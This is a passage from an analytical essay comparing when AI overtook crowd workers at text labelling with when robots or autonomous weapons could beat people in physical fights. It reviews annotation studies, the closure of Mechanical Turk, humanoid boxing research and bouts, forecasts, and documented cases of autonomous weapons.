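| Best model (Kimi K3 with web search) | 94.5% |
| Majority vote of students and self-described English experts | 86.2% |
| Local students | 80.8% |
| 20 people selected for good performance | 78.5% |
| Crowd workers with no claimed expertise | 69.0% |
| Crowd workers who claimed expertise in English | 68.5% |

The top score belongs to one local student. She saw only 48 comments, so each answer was worth about two points, and as the best of 73 people she may have been a bit lucky. But her comments seem to have been harder than average, because the best model on that subset got only 89.9 percent, about three answers fewer than she did. Very good annotators can probably still match the best models at this task, but a requester who hires from a crowd doesn't usually get someone that good.

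The crowd workers came from Prolific, a platform used mostly for research, and they did badly even though Hartmann offered them £15 an hour, which is considered very high there. So low pay, the explanation suggested by the critic of Yelp's study, can't be the whole reason that crowds lose these contests. The participants were all women aged 20 to 27, whom Hartmann expected to be especially good at this task, so a more typical crowd might have done worse.

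The majority vote was also disappointing, at 86.2 percent accuracy. About 13 people voted on the average comment, and each was right about 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority should have been right more than 90 percent of the time, which suggests that many people were making the same mistakes. At 41 cents an answer, 13 votes on a comment also cost more than $5.

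Whether Hartmann's crowd workers or local students were cheaper depends on which answers are counted. The crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 comments. He discarded 23 of the 41 workers who had claimed expertise but still paid them, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable comments. Local students cost $68.75 per 100, so he judged them cheaper per usable answer. However, the crowd was cheaper per correct answer, at $59.82 per 100 compared with $85.13 for the students.

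The $93.33 figure probably overstates the price of crowd work. Hartmann removed people who scored below chance on comments that needed context, then kept only the better half of the rest, so some of the workers he discarded may have been just mediocre. The same filter kept only two of the seven local students. If he had included the other five students' discarded work in the students' price, as he did for the crowd, it would have been about $240 per 100.

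He said only that he spent far less on the models. He argued that a figure would be misleading because AI companies sell their services at a loss and their fees leave out environmental costs. He did discuss a study by Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2026), who paid $104 for GPT-5 to label more than 140,000 short passages and found that its labels matched their own 98 to 99 percent of the time. That is about $7 for 10,000 labels, whereas Hartmann's crowd would have charged about $4,100 for 10,000 comments.

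The two jobs were different, and Reddit conversations are longer than Morin and Marttinen Larsson's passages, so the cost ratio for the same job would be smaller. But it would have to shrink several hundredfold before the crowd became competitive. If GPT-5's fees rose a hundredfold, a label would cost about 7 cents, still well below the 41 cents that Hartmann's workers cost before he discarded any of them. His worry about subsidised prices is a good reason not to forecast future prices from today's fees, but a subsidy doesn't seem big enough to change which is the better buy.

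AI also improved quickly at this task. GPT-3 did poorly when Hartmann tried it in 2022. By late 2024, a Claude Sonnet model had passed 80 percent on two standard measures of accuracy. While he was preparing the 2026 paper, the number of people in the top ten kept falling as new models came out, until only two people were left.

However, general language models are not always the best software for these tasks. Hartmann reports that more traditional systems clearly beat language models in a 2025 competition on identifying which words in a text refer to the same thing. One traditional system took 16 minutes to process data that took a language model about a day and a half. If either kind of system outperformed crowd workers, that would count as AI overtaking them.

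### Tasks where customers still want a person

Human crowd workers keep an advantage when the task is to learn something about people. Suppose that 30 percent of a shop's customers would buy a green can opener. If the shop asks 1,000 of them at random, its estimate will usually be within 3 points of the truth. If it instead asks a language model 1,000 times, and the answer is yes half the time, its estimate will be close to 50 percent. Asking more times will make that estimate look more precise without bringing it closer to 30 percent.

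Models can sometimes imitate the answers of particular groups fairly well, and Veselovsky and colleagues cite several experiments of this kind. But someone still has to ask real people to check the imitation, especially for a new product or a change in public mood that the model's training data doesn't cover. AI might reduce the number of people a survey needs, but not to zero.

The same applies to experiments on human behaviour. The summarising task that Veselovsky and colleagues reused came from a study of how people lose information as they pass it along. A machine's summary would have been useless for that, however accurate it was. Workers who use AI therefore do the most damage in the work where people are hardest to replace, because the requester pays for a person's opinion and may get a chatbot's guess at one. A platform that could prove its workers were answering for themselves could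 sell something a language model can't supply.

People also seem better at noticing when a question has no clear answer. Shore and colleagues (2025), whom Hartmann cites, found that language models could do well on clear sentences or spot ambiguous ones, but not both at once, while people adjusted naturally. Hartmann saw something similar when he let GPT-5 look up the conversation around a comment. In one version of the test, it looked up the context for 106 comments, though he thought only 28 of them needed it. It was 84 percent accurate on those 106 comments and 94 percent accurate on the rest. Some of that difference may be because the comments it looked up were harder, but GPT-5 also did better on the context-dependent comments when it had no access to the context.

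His human annotators also helped by exposing a flaw in the instructions, which told them to treat words like "everyone" as plural but also said that statements about all members of a group were generic. Many people followed the second rule and lost marks for it, while the models tended to follow the instructions as written. Hartmann concluded that his categories needed revising. A requester who relied entirely on software might never learn that the instructions were confused. Accepting "generic" for the disputed comments would not have changed the result, however, because it raised the selected annotators' average by only about one point.

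None of these advantages protects ordinary labelling jobs very well, because a requester can hire a few careful people to test the instructions and the doubtful cases, then give the other 10,000 items to a model.

### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers on 30 July 2026 and said the change would not affect existing ones. Less than four weeks later, it announced that it was closing the whole service. Tech Policy Press' *mechanical turk is closing the workers who built ai are still here* (2026) reports that the news broke on 25 August, that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw a banner about it on the site, and that most of the workers its author met learned of the closure from one another.

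MTurk closed on 30 September, and tasks that nobody had submitted by then expired. According to Amazon (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, after which the system would approve it automatically. Amazon also withdrew MTurk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, its services that companies use to label data and check software output.

TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes that Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure, so 30 September 2026 can't be treated as the day AI overtook crowd workers.

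Neglect by Amazon and competition from other platforms are a fairly good alternative to AI as an explanation for MTurk's decline. Krista Pawloski, a longtime MTurk worker and an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, said that the platform had been declining for years because Amazon put less into it while competitors appeared, and that many workers had moved to those competitors. The Next Web, which reports her comments, also noticed that the site's copyright line still ended in 2018.

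Pawloski added that some insurance and travel companies still relied on MTurk for data work and were scrambling to find another platform. If a language model could already do their tasks well at a thirtieth of the price, many of them would probably use it instead. They may have had reasons not to, such as privacy or a need for human review, or five weeks may have been too little time to test a model. Either way, some demand for crowd workers remained when Amazon shut MTurk down.

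The timing doesn't suggest that AI simply replaced crowd workers either. Gilardi and colleagues found in 2023 that AI could label text much more cheaply than crowd workers, and mostly better, but MTurk stayed open for another three years. Its closure is weak evidence that AI had taken much of the work, and poor evidence of when that happened.

### The demand for expert data

Meanwhile, AI companies are paying people a great deal to produce data for their models. Mercor, founded in 2023, hires lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to judge models' answers and help improve them. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build AI models, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

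That would be about $400 million in six months, more than the $250 million that MTurk workers might have earned in a year on a generous estimate. In November, investors put another $750 million into Mercor at a $20 billion valuation, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He runs Mercor, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but his customers' spending is harder to dismiss. It suggests that AI still needs people, despite MTurk's closure.

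AI companies' spending on experts is weak evidence that AI hasn't overtaken crowd workers, because a doctor who spends an hour criticising a model's diagnosis isn't doing a microtask. The companies may be paying for experts because their models are now good enough at the simple work. To show that AI hadn't overtaken crowd workers, someone would need to find customers who still choose people for ordinary labels after a fair trial of both.

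The market for experts could also shrink. Mercor depends heavily on a few AI companies, which might bring the work in-house or stop needing it. Some researchers think simulated software environments, in which a model learns by attempting tasks, could replace part of human feedback. Mercor seems to take this possibility seriously, since it announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments.

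## Whether a robot can beat a person in an unarmed fight

AI was better value for money than crowd workers for much text labelling by 2023, but no date can yet be given for a robot beating a person in an unarmed fight. By November 2026 humanoid robots had fought each other in public many times and had fought people a few times, nearly always with a person controlling them. The robots that box on their own are research systems, and so far they have boxed only other robots.

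### A fair test

In a fair test, the robot's own software chooses every step and strike. A person may only switch the robot on and hold an emergency stop. The robot should also find its opponent with onboard sensors, because cameras around the ring or markers on the opponent's body would make this easier.

A fight is a fair test only if both sides are unarmed and the person is trying to win. A person who boxes a robot for a video has good reasons to hold back, since the machine is expensive and the audience came for a show. A cash prize for beating the robot would give the person more reason to try to win.

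The test also needs a rule for winning. The rules for robot fights at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, could be a starting point. Global Times' *Real-world humanoid skills tested freestyle fighting at 2nd WHRG* (2026) describes three two-minute rounds, with one point for an effective strike and three for a sweep or a difficult kick. A knockdown earned six points if the fallen robot got up within ten seconds, and won the round if it didn't.

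Points for strikes would work less well in a fight between a robot and a person, because the person can punch a metal frame repeatedly without damaging it. Knockdowns are a better measure because a fall is bad for either fighter.

One genuine win would meet the milestone, but it could be luck. A robot that wins one fight in five has about a 49 percent chance of winning at least one of three (1 − 0.8³). A series of fights against several people would be much more convincing.

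### Whether strength and weight are enough

Machines have long been stronger than people, but strength alone isn't enough to win a fight. An industrial arm that lifts car bodies can injure or kill anyone within its reach. However, factories bolt these arms to the floor, so an opponent can stay safe by standing farther away. The arm also usually repeats a fixed movement whether or not a person is there.

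A fair test needs a weight limit. A driverless taxi weighs about two tonnes and steers itself, so in a locked arena it would beat almost anyone. But that would show only that software can steer something heavy at a person, which is closer to using a weapon than to fighting. The Beijing games had classes of 40, 58 and 80 kilograms, and the heaviest is about the weight of an ordinary man.

A robot keeps some advantage even over a person of equal weight. Liu Yiliang, a member of Peking University's team at the games, told Global Times that robots are made largely of rigid materials, so one that weighs about as much as a person can still hit very hard. He thought that humanoids could already serve as boxing sparring partners to some extent, and that safety was the bigger obstacle to bouts with people.

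### What the robot has to do

Most robots in recent fights are one of two Chinese models, Unitree's G1 or EngineAI's T800. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms (Qiao, *China's Unitree Hosts World's First Android Boxing Contest*, 2025). The T800 is adult-sized, at 1.73 metres and 75 kilograms (Shenzhen Bowen Media Infotech, *ARC Stages Singapore's First Full-Sized Humanoid Fight Night*, 2026).

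The robot first has to see its opponent. T3's *This hardcore kung fu robot looks like CGI but scarily isn't* notes that the G1 has depth cameras and a laser scanner, so it can measure distances. In a fight it would also have to tell a fist from a shoulder while both are moving and one hides the other.

A robot has to predict punches, as human boxers do. A fist that starts 60 centimetres away and travels at 8 metres a second lands in 75 milliseconds, but people need roughly 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so boxers watch an opponent's shoulders and feet to guess what is coming. A robot controller that updates 50 times a second can respond three or four times before the punch lands, but the robot's motors still need time to move its body.

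Balance is harder for a robot than it looks, because a robot that has taken a blow topples like an upside-down pendulum. If the blow delivers an impulse *J* to a robot of mass *m* with its centre of mass at height *h*, the robot starts to move at speed *J*/*m*. To stop itself, it has to put a foot down at a distance of about

*d* = (*J*/*m*) × √(*h*/*g*)

in the direction of the push, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. Take a kick of 50 newton-seconds, enough to set a 50-kilogram weight moving at one metre a second. If the G1's centre of mass is 0.7 metres up, it needs a step of about 38 centimetres. The T800, with its centre of mass at perhaps 0.95 metres, needs only 21. A kick twice as hard would require the G1 to step 76 centimetres, more than half its own height. Delay makes this worse, since the G1's step has to be about 45 percent longer for every tenth of a second it waits.

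The robot also has to hurt or hold its opponent without knocking itself over, because a punch pushes back on whoever throws it. Holding is probably harder than punching, because the opponent can pull and twist for as long as the hold lasts, while the push from a punch is over almost at once.

A robot that falls must get up, which many humanoids can now do. The battery has to last only a few minutes for a bout of this length, but a competitor at the Beijing games said that battery level was one of the things that changed how a move came out.

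### How engineers train a robot to box

*RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu et al., 2026) trained G1 robots to box without a human operator, using reinforcement learning almost entirely in simulation. Random trial and error doesn't work well when applied directly to the robot's joints. A G1 has 29 joints, and most combinations of their positions make it fall over, so it never learns which punches work.

So the researchers first recorded professional boxers in motion-capture suits and mirrored the recordings left to right, which gave them about 30 minutes of punches, footwork and defence. They adapted these movements to the G1's body and rewarded a simulated robot for copying them without falling.

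A second program then compressed what the robot had learned into a much simpler set of controls by learning to turn 32 numbers into commands for all 29 joints. Because the program had learned from the copied movements, most settings of the 32 numbers produced something like boxing, and the robot could experiment without collapsing.

The robot learned to fight only after this. It practised hitting an opponent that stood still, and then two simulated robots fought each other while both kept learning. A robot that trains only against its opponent's latest tactics can forget how to beat the old ones. To prevent this, each robot also learned an average of its past successful tactics. The researchers ran 4,096 simulated environments at once on a single graphics card.

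The finished system won 95 percent of its simulated bouts against a version that had practised only on the standing opponent, and every bout against one that had learned by controlling the joints directly. These differences are large, but a bout ended as soon as any part of a robot except its feet touched the ground, so staying upright was a big part of winning. Yin and colleagues also counted any strike above 10 newtons as landing, which is about the force needed to hold up a litre of water and too little to beat a person in a fight.

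To prepare the software for real machines, they varied the simulation during training by changing the contact materials, shifting the robot's centre of mass, adding small errors to the joints and occasionally pushing the robot. Software that copes with these variations is more likely to cope with real floors and motors.

Two real G1s then boxed each other, with each robot's own processor choosing its movements 50 times a second. Yin and colleagues report that the robots stayed stable while making contact, but give no scores. The system also located each robot using markers on its pelvis. A fair test would do without them, since a human opponent wouldn't wear any.

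### Boxing as an extra skill

Training a robot to box may already take little computing time once the robot can move well. In *HoloBoxing*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a general controller that could already make a simulated G1 follow requested movements. They left the controller unchanged and trained only a small planner, which decides where the robot's pelvis, wrists and ankles should be over the next tenth of a second. Training the planner took seven minutes on one graphics card, excluding the work of building the controller, preparing the data and finding good settings.

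They then held a league of 150 simulated bouts, in which each system fought 50. These are the results for two versions of HoloBoxing and two earlier systems, RoboStriker and GGSD:

| System | Won | Lost | Drawn | Hits landed | Hits taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoloBoxing, 21 minutes of training | 41 | 3 | 6 | 327 | 64 |
| HoloBoxing, 7 minutes of training | 26 | 17 | 7 | 76 | 196 |
| RoboStriker | 28 | 22 | 0 | 337 | 29 |
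| GGSD | 20 | 25 | 5 | 69 | 155 |

A system could do well in this league by staying on its feet while its opponent fell over. RoboStriker landed more than eleven times as many hits as it took but lost 22 bouts. In ten bouts against the seven-minute version of HoloBoxing, it landed 85 hits and took 4, but it fell six times and lost four bouts. The seven-minute version won 26 bouts in all, four of them without landing a scoring punch.

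This is a bit unfair to RoboStriker, because Ma and colleagues ran its published software in their own simulator without retraining it. But if a change of simulator can make a good robot boxer fall over, a real human opponent should cause it much more trouble.

Most of the effort in HoloBoxing went into a controller for general movement, and adding boxing took only seven minutes. That matters for the length of the gap between the milestones, because it looks like an early case of fighting skill arriving as a by-product of better robots for work. This is consistent with Christiano's argument.

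### Why a resisting person is hard to simulate

A simulator computes motion in small steps. RoboStriker's used one step every 5 milliseconds, so a blow lasting 10 milliseconds took up only two. The simulator has to calculate from those two steps how hard the bodies pushed on each other and how they bounced apart, and a small error in stiffness or friction can decide whether the robot stays up. A human body is harder to model than a robot's shell, which engineers can measure, because muscles tense and relax and skin and clothing slip. In a wrestling hold, these errors can build up over several seconds.

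Human behaviour is an even bigger problem. In RoboStriker and HoloBoxing, the simulated opponent is another robot with similar training, so it boxes much as the learner does. A person might kick the robot or grab its arm and pull, and the robot may have no good response to moves that weren't in its training.

Training against real people would fix this but would be very slow. If 4,096 simulated robots box for one hour at normal speed, they gain almost six months of experience in total. No group of volunteers could supply that much, and many would get hurt. Recordings of people fighting each other help, though HoloBoxing's planner learned from only about three and a half minutes of original motion. Such recordings also show how a person reacts to another person, who is warmer, softer and much easier to read than a robot.

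### Robot fights in 2025 and 2026

In Hangzhou on 25 May 2025, Unitree staged what it called the first boxing match between humanoid robots. Human operators at ringside controlled the four G1 robots with remote controls and voice commands (Africanews, 2025). Popular Science's *In world’s first humanoid boxing match, gloating robot face plants* adds that the robots briefly performed some pre-programmed moves by themselves. Asia Times described the attacks as more like pushes than strikes, and some robots lost their balance after kicking or stepping backwards.

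The first World Humanoid Robot Games that August included kickboxing, and Smithsonian magazine (2025) describes robots at the games falling and stumbling into and over one another. In Las Vegas the following January, the fighting robots copied the movements of human "pilots", and AFP's *Humanoid robots go for knockout in high-tech Vegas fight night* (2026) reports that they still stumbled a bit as they swung and kicked.

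By the summer of 2026 the robots were hitting much harder. On 16 July EngineAI opened a tournament in Shenzhen in which 32 teams all used its T800 robot. Geo News' *China hosts world's first humanoid robot MMA tournament* (2026) reports that more than 200 teams had entered, that the finalists added their own software and hardware, and that the prize pool was about $1.48 million. In the opening bout one robot's head came off. *Robots battle with punches, high kicks and even fight on* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it kept punching without its head sensors and finished the match. That is an advantage over a person, but if losing the sensors had little effect, the robot may not have been relying on them to find its opponent. The finals were due in December, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robots locked in fierce combat* (2026).

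Probably none of these events featured robots that fought entirely on their own. People in the field should have known if any had, but Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told Global Times at the Beijing games in August that the robots were not yet fully autonomous and that freestyle fighting without human control was still some way off. Teams at those games again had human operators. One Peking University operator, a boxer himself, said that judging distance and timing for the robot had much in common with boxing.

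For an event on 7 October, organisers in Singapore hired professional fighters to wear motion-capture suits, and G1 and T800 robots copied their movements in real time. In the lightweight bout, Lukas Leasure, a professional in mixed martial arts (MMA), ducked low and countered, and his G1 knocked the other G1 to the mat. The founder of the company behind the event called it a demonstration and "not yet the sport" in the company's press release, issued by Shenzhen Bowen Media Infotech.

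The American company Robot Entertainment Kombat (REK) held three more bouts between robots in San Francisco on 20 November. In one, a robot about 1.8 metres tall kicked its opponent so hard that the opponent couldn't get up, and technicians carried it away on a stretcher. VietNamNet's *Robot hình người tung cước, đấu lưỡi dao trên võ đài* reports that people chose every attack with handheld controllers, while the AI kept the robots balanced. REK fitted metal blades to the robots' hands for the final, so that bout wouldn't count as an unarmed fight.

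In eighteen months, humanoid robots went from pushing softly to kicking hard enough to disable another robot. They made much less progress in deciding for themselves when to kick.

### Bouts against people

At the CES technology show in Las Vegas in January 2026, Sky News reporter Rowland Manthorpe boxed a Unitree G1 robot. *Human vs Robot Boxing Fight Ends in Surprise Domination* (McDougall, 2026) quotes his account. His first punch hurt his arm and felt like hitting a brick wall. He then kicked the robot, which reeled into the ropes, and kicked it again after it got up. He thought it had no chance of beating him or even landing a blow. But he also thought it failed to dodge partly because Unitree wanted people to enjoy themselves and win, so the fight is weak evidence of the best a G1 could do.

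A reporter for Fast Company (2026) boxed a G1 at the same show, then advised readers to fight the robot rather than dance against it, and to wear a groin guard.

Two months later, eWeek's *Chinese Humanoid Robot Wins Boxing Match Against Human* (2026) reported that a G1 had beaten a reporter visiting Unitree, its manufacturer. This was not a fair test, because the bout took place on the manufacturer's premises against someone who had come for a story. It would be much stronger evidence if the robot had chosen its own punches and the reporter had badly wanted to win.

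The best-known fight took place in San Francisco on 18 September 2026, when REK put Frankie LaPenna, an internet performer, in a cage with three humanoids one after another. He beat two of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Human vs. Robot' cage match was a hit* (2026). International Business Times' *California Orders a Halt to Human-vs-Robot Cage Fights* reports that a pilot controlled the robot through a virtual-reality system and it knocked LaPenna down and drove him into the padded walls. He hurt his hand on its metal frame. The software handled only basics such as balance, according to Infobae's *California detiene los combates no autorizados entre peleadores humanos y robots humanoides* (2026).

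Even with a human making the decisions, the robots lost two of three fights to an amateur. REK's chief executive, Cix Liv, said he thought the robots were ready for amateurs but not yet for MMA fighters. He also said the company hadn't wanted to hurt LaPenna, which suggests the pilot may have held back.

LaPenna may have held back too. ynet's *הקרב ששובר את הרשת* questioned whether a 44-second video of the fight was genuine, since he hardly hit the robot, at times didn't seem to be trying his hardest, and flew several metres after a suspicious-looking kick. It pointed out that nobody had yet seen a humanoid fight a professional who was really trying to win.

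A proper test may now be harder to arrange, at least in California. Five days after the fight, the state's athletic commission ordered REK to stop holding bouts involving a human unless the commission approves them. Liv replied that the law covers only matches between two persons. The commission's concern is reasonable, but if regulators elsewhere share it, a robot capable of beating a person might exist for some time before anyone allows the fight.

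### Table tennis, drone racing and running

Robots have done much better in sports without physical contact. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that a robot arm mounted on rails had beaten 13 of 29 people at table tennis. It beat all the beginners and 55 percent of the intermediate players, but lost to everyone more advanced. Its opponents always served because it couldn't. By October 2026 the Los Angeles Times was referring to a study in which AI robots had defeated elite players.

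These matches show that a machine can follow a fast object, predict where it will go and respond in time. A punch requires the same skills. But the ball is light and always the same shape, the robot doesn't have to balance, and the opponent stays on the other side of a table.

AI has beaten people at drone racing, where a physical machine can crash. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich raced a drone called Swift against three human champions, who flew their drones by remote control. Swift used its own camera and motion sensors, and it had learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, with corrections from real flights. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. However, some of its losses came from collisions, and its software followed the gates without taking account of the other drone. A fighting robot would have to respond to its opponent.

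Swift is still useful evidence about human pilots, because it beat the best of them at drone racing on comparable machines. Software could also outperform pilots at controlling humanoids, particularly as a human operator needs time to see a punch and pass on a command. REK's record with a pilot may therefore not be an upper limit on what its robots could do alone.

Legged robots have improved most clearly at running. At the games of August 2025, the fastest humanoid ran 1,500 metres in 6 minutes 29 seconds, or about 3.9 metres a second. The human record is 3 minutes 26 seconds, or about 7.3 metres a second. The Los Angeles Times has since reported that a humanoid called Lightning ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, averaging about 7 metres a second and beating the human record by several minutes. A robot that fast could catch almost anybody, which the industrial arm can't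 do. But running on a road means repeating one movement without an opponent interfering.

### Forecasts of physical skill

Forecasts about humanoid fighters are hard to find, so the closest evidence comes from other physical tasks. Weller and Gould (2017), in *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task*, described a survey by Oxford and Yale researchers in which AI researchers estimated that AI would take over truck driving in 2027 and surgery in 2053. The respondents also gave a median estimate of about 2028 for when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets.

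That forecast now looks slightly cautious. At Lightning's average speed, a robot would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run it. One result doesn't validate the other dates, though. The researchers gave a distant date for surgery, which suggests they expected careful contact with a human body to be much harder than running.

In football, robots would have to face opponents. Metaculus' *When will robots win a game of association football (soccer)* (2023) concerns a game against professional human players. In May 2025 the median forecast was December 2044, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from July 2036 to July 2058. Only nine people had answered. Forecasters on a related question gave a 55 percent chance that the robot-football organisation RoboCup will announce such a win before 2050.

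A penalty shootout is much simpler than an unarmed fight. In October 2024, the 29 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an anthropomorphic robot with artificial intelligence win in a football (soccer)* (2024) gave a robot a 75 percent chance of beating a professional in a shootout before 1 January 2035.

An unarmed fight against an ordinary adult is probably harder than the shootout, because the opponent hits back. It should be easier than the football match, which requires eleven robots to play together for ninety minutes against some of the best athletes in the world. If so, these forecasts imply a date between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. They come from very few people. They also predate the half-marathon record and were made before anyone had trained a robot to box in seven minutes, so the earlier part of that range seems more likely.

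## Weapons, and physical harm by AI without a robot body

Forecasts that put a robot's first win in the 2030s or 2040s apply only to unarmed fights. If weapons count, machines were able to defeat people long before Mechanical Turk opened, so the claim that AI will be worth more than crowd workers first is wrong.

In 1943 the German and Allied navies began using torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The crew chose when and roughly where to fire, and the torpedo found the ship by itself. Some of these torpedoes sank ships with people aboard. If that counts as a machine winning a fight, *F* is 1943. With *C* at 2023, when language models were better value than crowd workers for much text labelling, *F* − *C* is −80 years.

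A torpedo from 1943 had no computer, so it is a stretch to call it AI. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons don't use AI, because the term describes what a weapon does after a person activates it. But the claim is about AI, so anyone who thinks it could win a physical fight first needs an example of a weapon controlled by something closer to software.

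Automated defence guns are a better candidate. Around 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a computer-controlled gun that shoots at incoming missiles. In automatic mode it picks a target and fires without waiting for an order, because people are too slow. A missile that travels at 300 metres a second and comes into view 5 kilometres away arrives in 17 seconds. In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down a crewed American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The two crew members were not fighting the gun, and both ejected safely.

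Whether such a machine acts on its own depends on which decisions we mean. An attack involves deciding whether to attack, when and where, what to hit, and how to reach it. The torpedo mostly handled how to reach the target. It also had a little influence over what it hit, since it steered toward the loudest sound, and Allied ships towed noisemakers to lure it away. Phalanx chooses both what to hit and how to hit it, but people still decide whether to fight, as they did with the torpedo.

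### An AI against a fighter pilot

The best-known contest between an AI and a skilled human fighter took place in a simulator. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to see whether software could learn close air combat. Eight teams entered, according to DARPA (2020). On 20 August 2020 the winning program, from a small contractor called Heron Systems, fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger and won 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the trials. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that he was an F-16 instructor and one of the best pilots the Air Force had.

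If the program and the pilot had been equally good, the program would have won all five rounds only one time in 32, so it probably had an advantage in that simulator. Five rounds are too few to show how big the advantage was, because a program that won only 55 percent of its rounds would still sweep all five about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The program also faced just one pilot, who may have needed more than five rounds to work out how it flew.

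The simulator left out much of real air combat. Fortune (2020) reports that the pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and the aircraft fired a kind of laser beam instead of bullets. A headset can't reproduce the forces that press on a pilot in a tight turn, and losing put him in no danger. The AI also received the other aircraft's exact position from the simulator, so it didn't have to spot it in the sky. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, told Fortune that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. DARPA officials thought AI had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat.

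DARPA then moved to real aircraft. In 2023 its software flew a modified F-16 against a human pilot in another F-16, with safety pilots on board. DARPA did not announce a winner.

The trials are still good evidence of skill. People set up the duel, but the software chose every turn and every shot, which is more than any boxing robot has clearly done at a public event. The software also had to respond to an opponent, whereas Swift, the racing drone, ignored the other aircraft. But the trials showed skill at only one kind of combat, with nobody in danger, so they don't settle when a machine first beat a person in a real fight.

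### The drone in Libya

One candidate for that date comes from the civil war in Libya between the internationally recognised government and the forces of Khalifa Haftar. In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the United Nations that the government's side had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers with piloted drones or with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel also wrote that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data connection. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the relevant passage.

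The panel's wording doesn't support the conclusion, drawn by some news outlets, that this was the first time a robot had killed people on its own initiative. The "or" leaves open which weapons did the hunting. A weapon's ability to attack without a connection doesn't show whether anybody used that ability on a given day. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel never said for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

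The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked targets autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had obvious reasons to deny it, so the denial doesn't settle much either. The passage is decent evidence that weapons with this ability had reached a battlefield, but poor evidence that one had beaten a person.

### Drones in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

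Much more evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides have built millions of drones. People make the important decisions for most of them. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine vision could home in on a target after losing contact with their operators, but could not tell targets apart without human help.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv that shows how people and software usually divide the work. A pilot flew the drone by hand, picked out an old car on a dirt road and waited for a signal that the drone had locked on. Then he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. This means an enemy can no longer stop the attack by jamming the radio link in the last part of the flight. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward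 fully autonomous drones* (2026), by the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe, describes a case from November 2025 in which a Ukrainian drone lost contact with its operator and still struck what was probably a Russian tank.

Armies pay for this partial ability because it saves drones. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, that automatic guidance at the end of a flight raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One or two drones can then do the job of eight or nine. The argument that useful AI comes early because customers will buy part of a job applies to weapons as well as to photo labelling, so it is a poor reason to expect armed AI to come late.

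The best-documented case of software choosing what to hit is a drone strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. The drone's Russian operators sent it to a particular gas station. Once it got close, its software chose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) called the drone "fully autonomous" in its headline, although people had chosen the gas station.

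Even so, the drone hardly won a fight. It hit a wall on its way to the gas station, and the explosion killed people who were probably never its targets, including one who was running away.

Two other reports would fit the milestone better if they were true. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July that his country had used a drone in Crimea that chose its own targets with no radio link to a pilot. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, in which ten drones reportedly cut their links to their operators, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Soldiers at the front are armed and try to shoot drones down, so most people would call this an armed fight. But the account of this test comes from one Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. The Ukrainian government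 hasn't confirmed it, and Ukraine's rules require a person to verify targets.

| Case | What people decided | What the software decided | Basis for this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on a probable tank, November 2025 | The target | How to reach it once the link failed | A weapons specialist's summary |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Which gas station to attack | What to hit there | Wreckage, the drone's software, officials |
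| Russian V2U drones, from early 2025 | When to launch | Possibly the target | The design of drones that Ukraine recovered |
| Crimea, date not given | When to launch | The target, reportedly | A former minister's statement |
| Near Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | When to release the drones | Which soldiers to attack, reportedly | One drone developer's statement |

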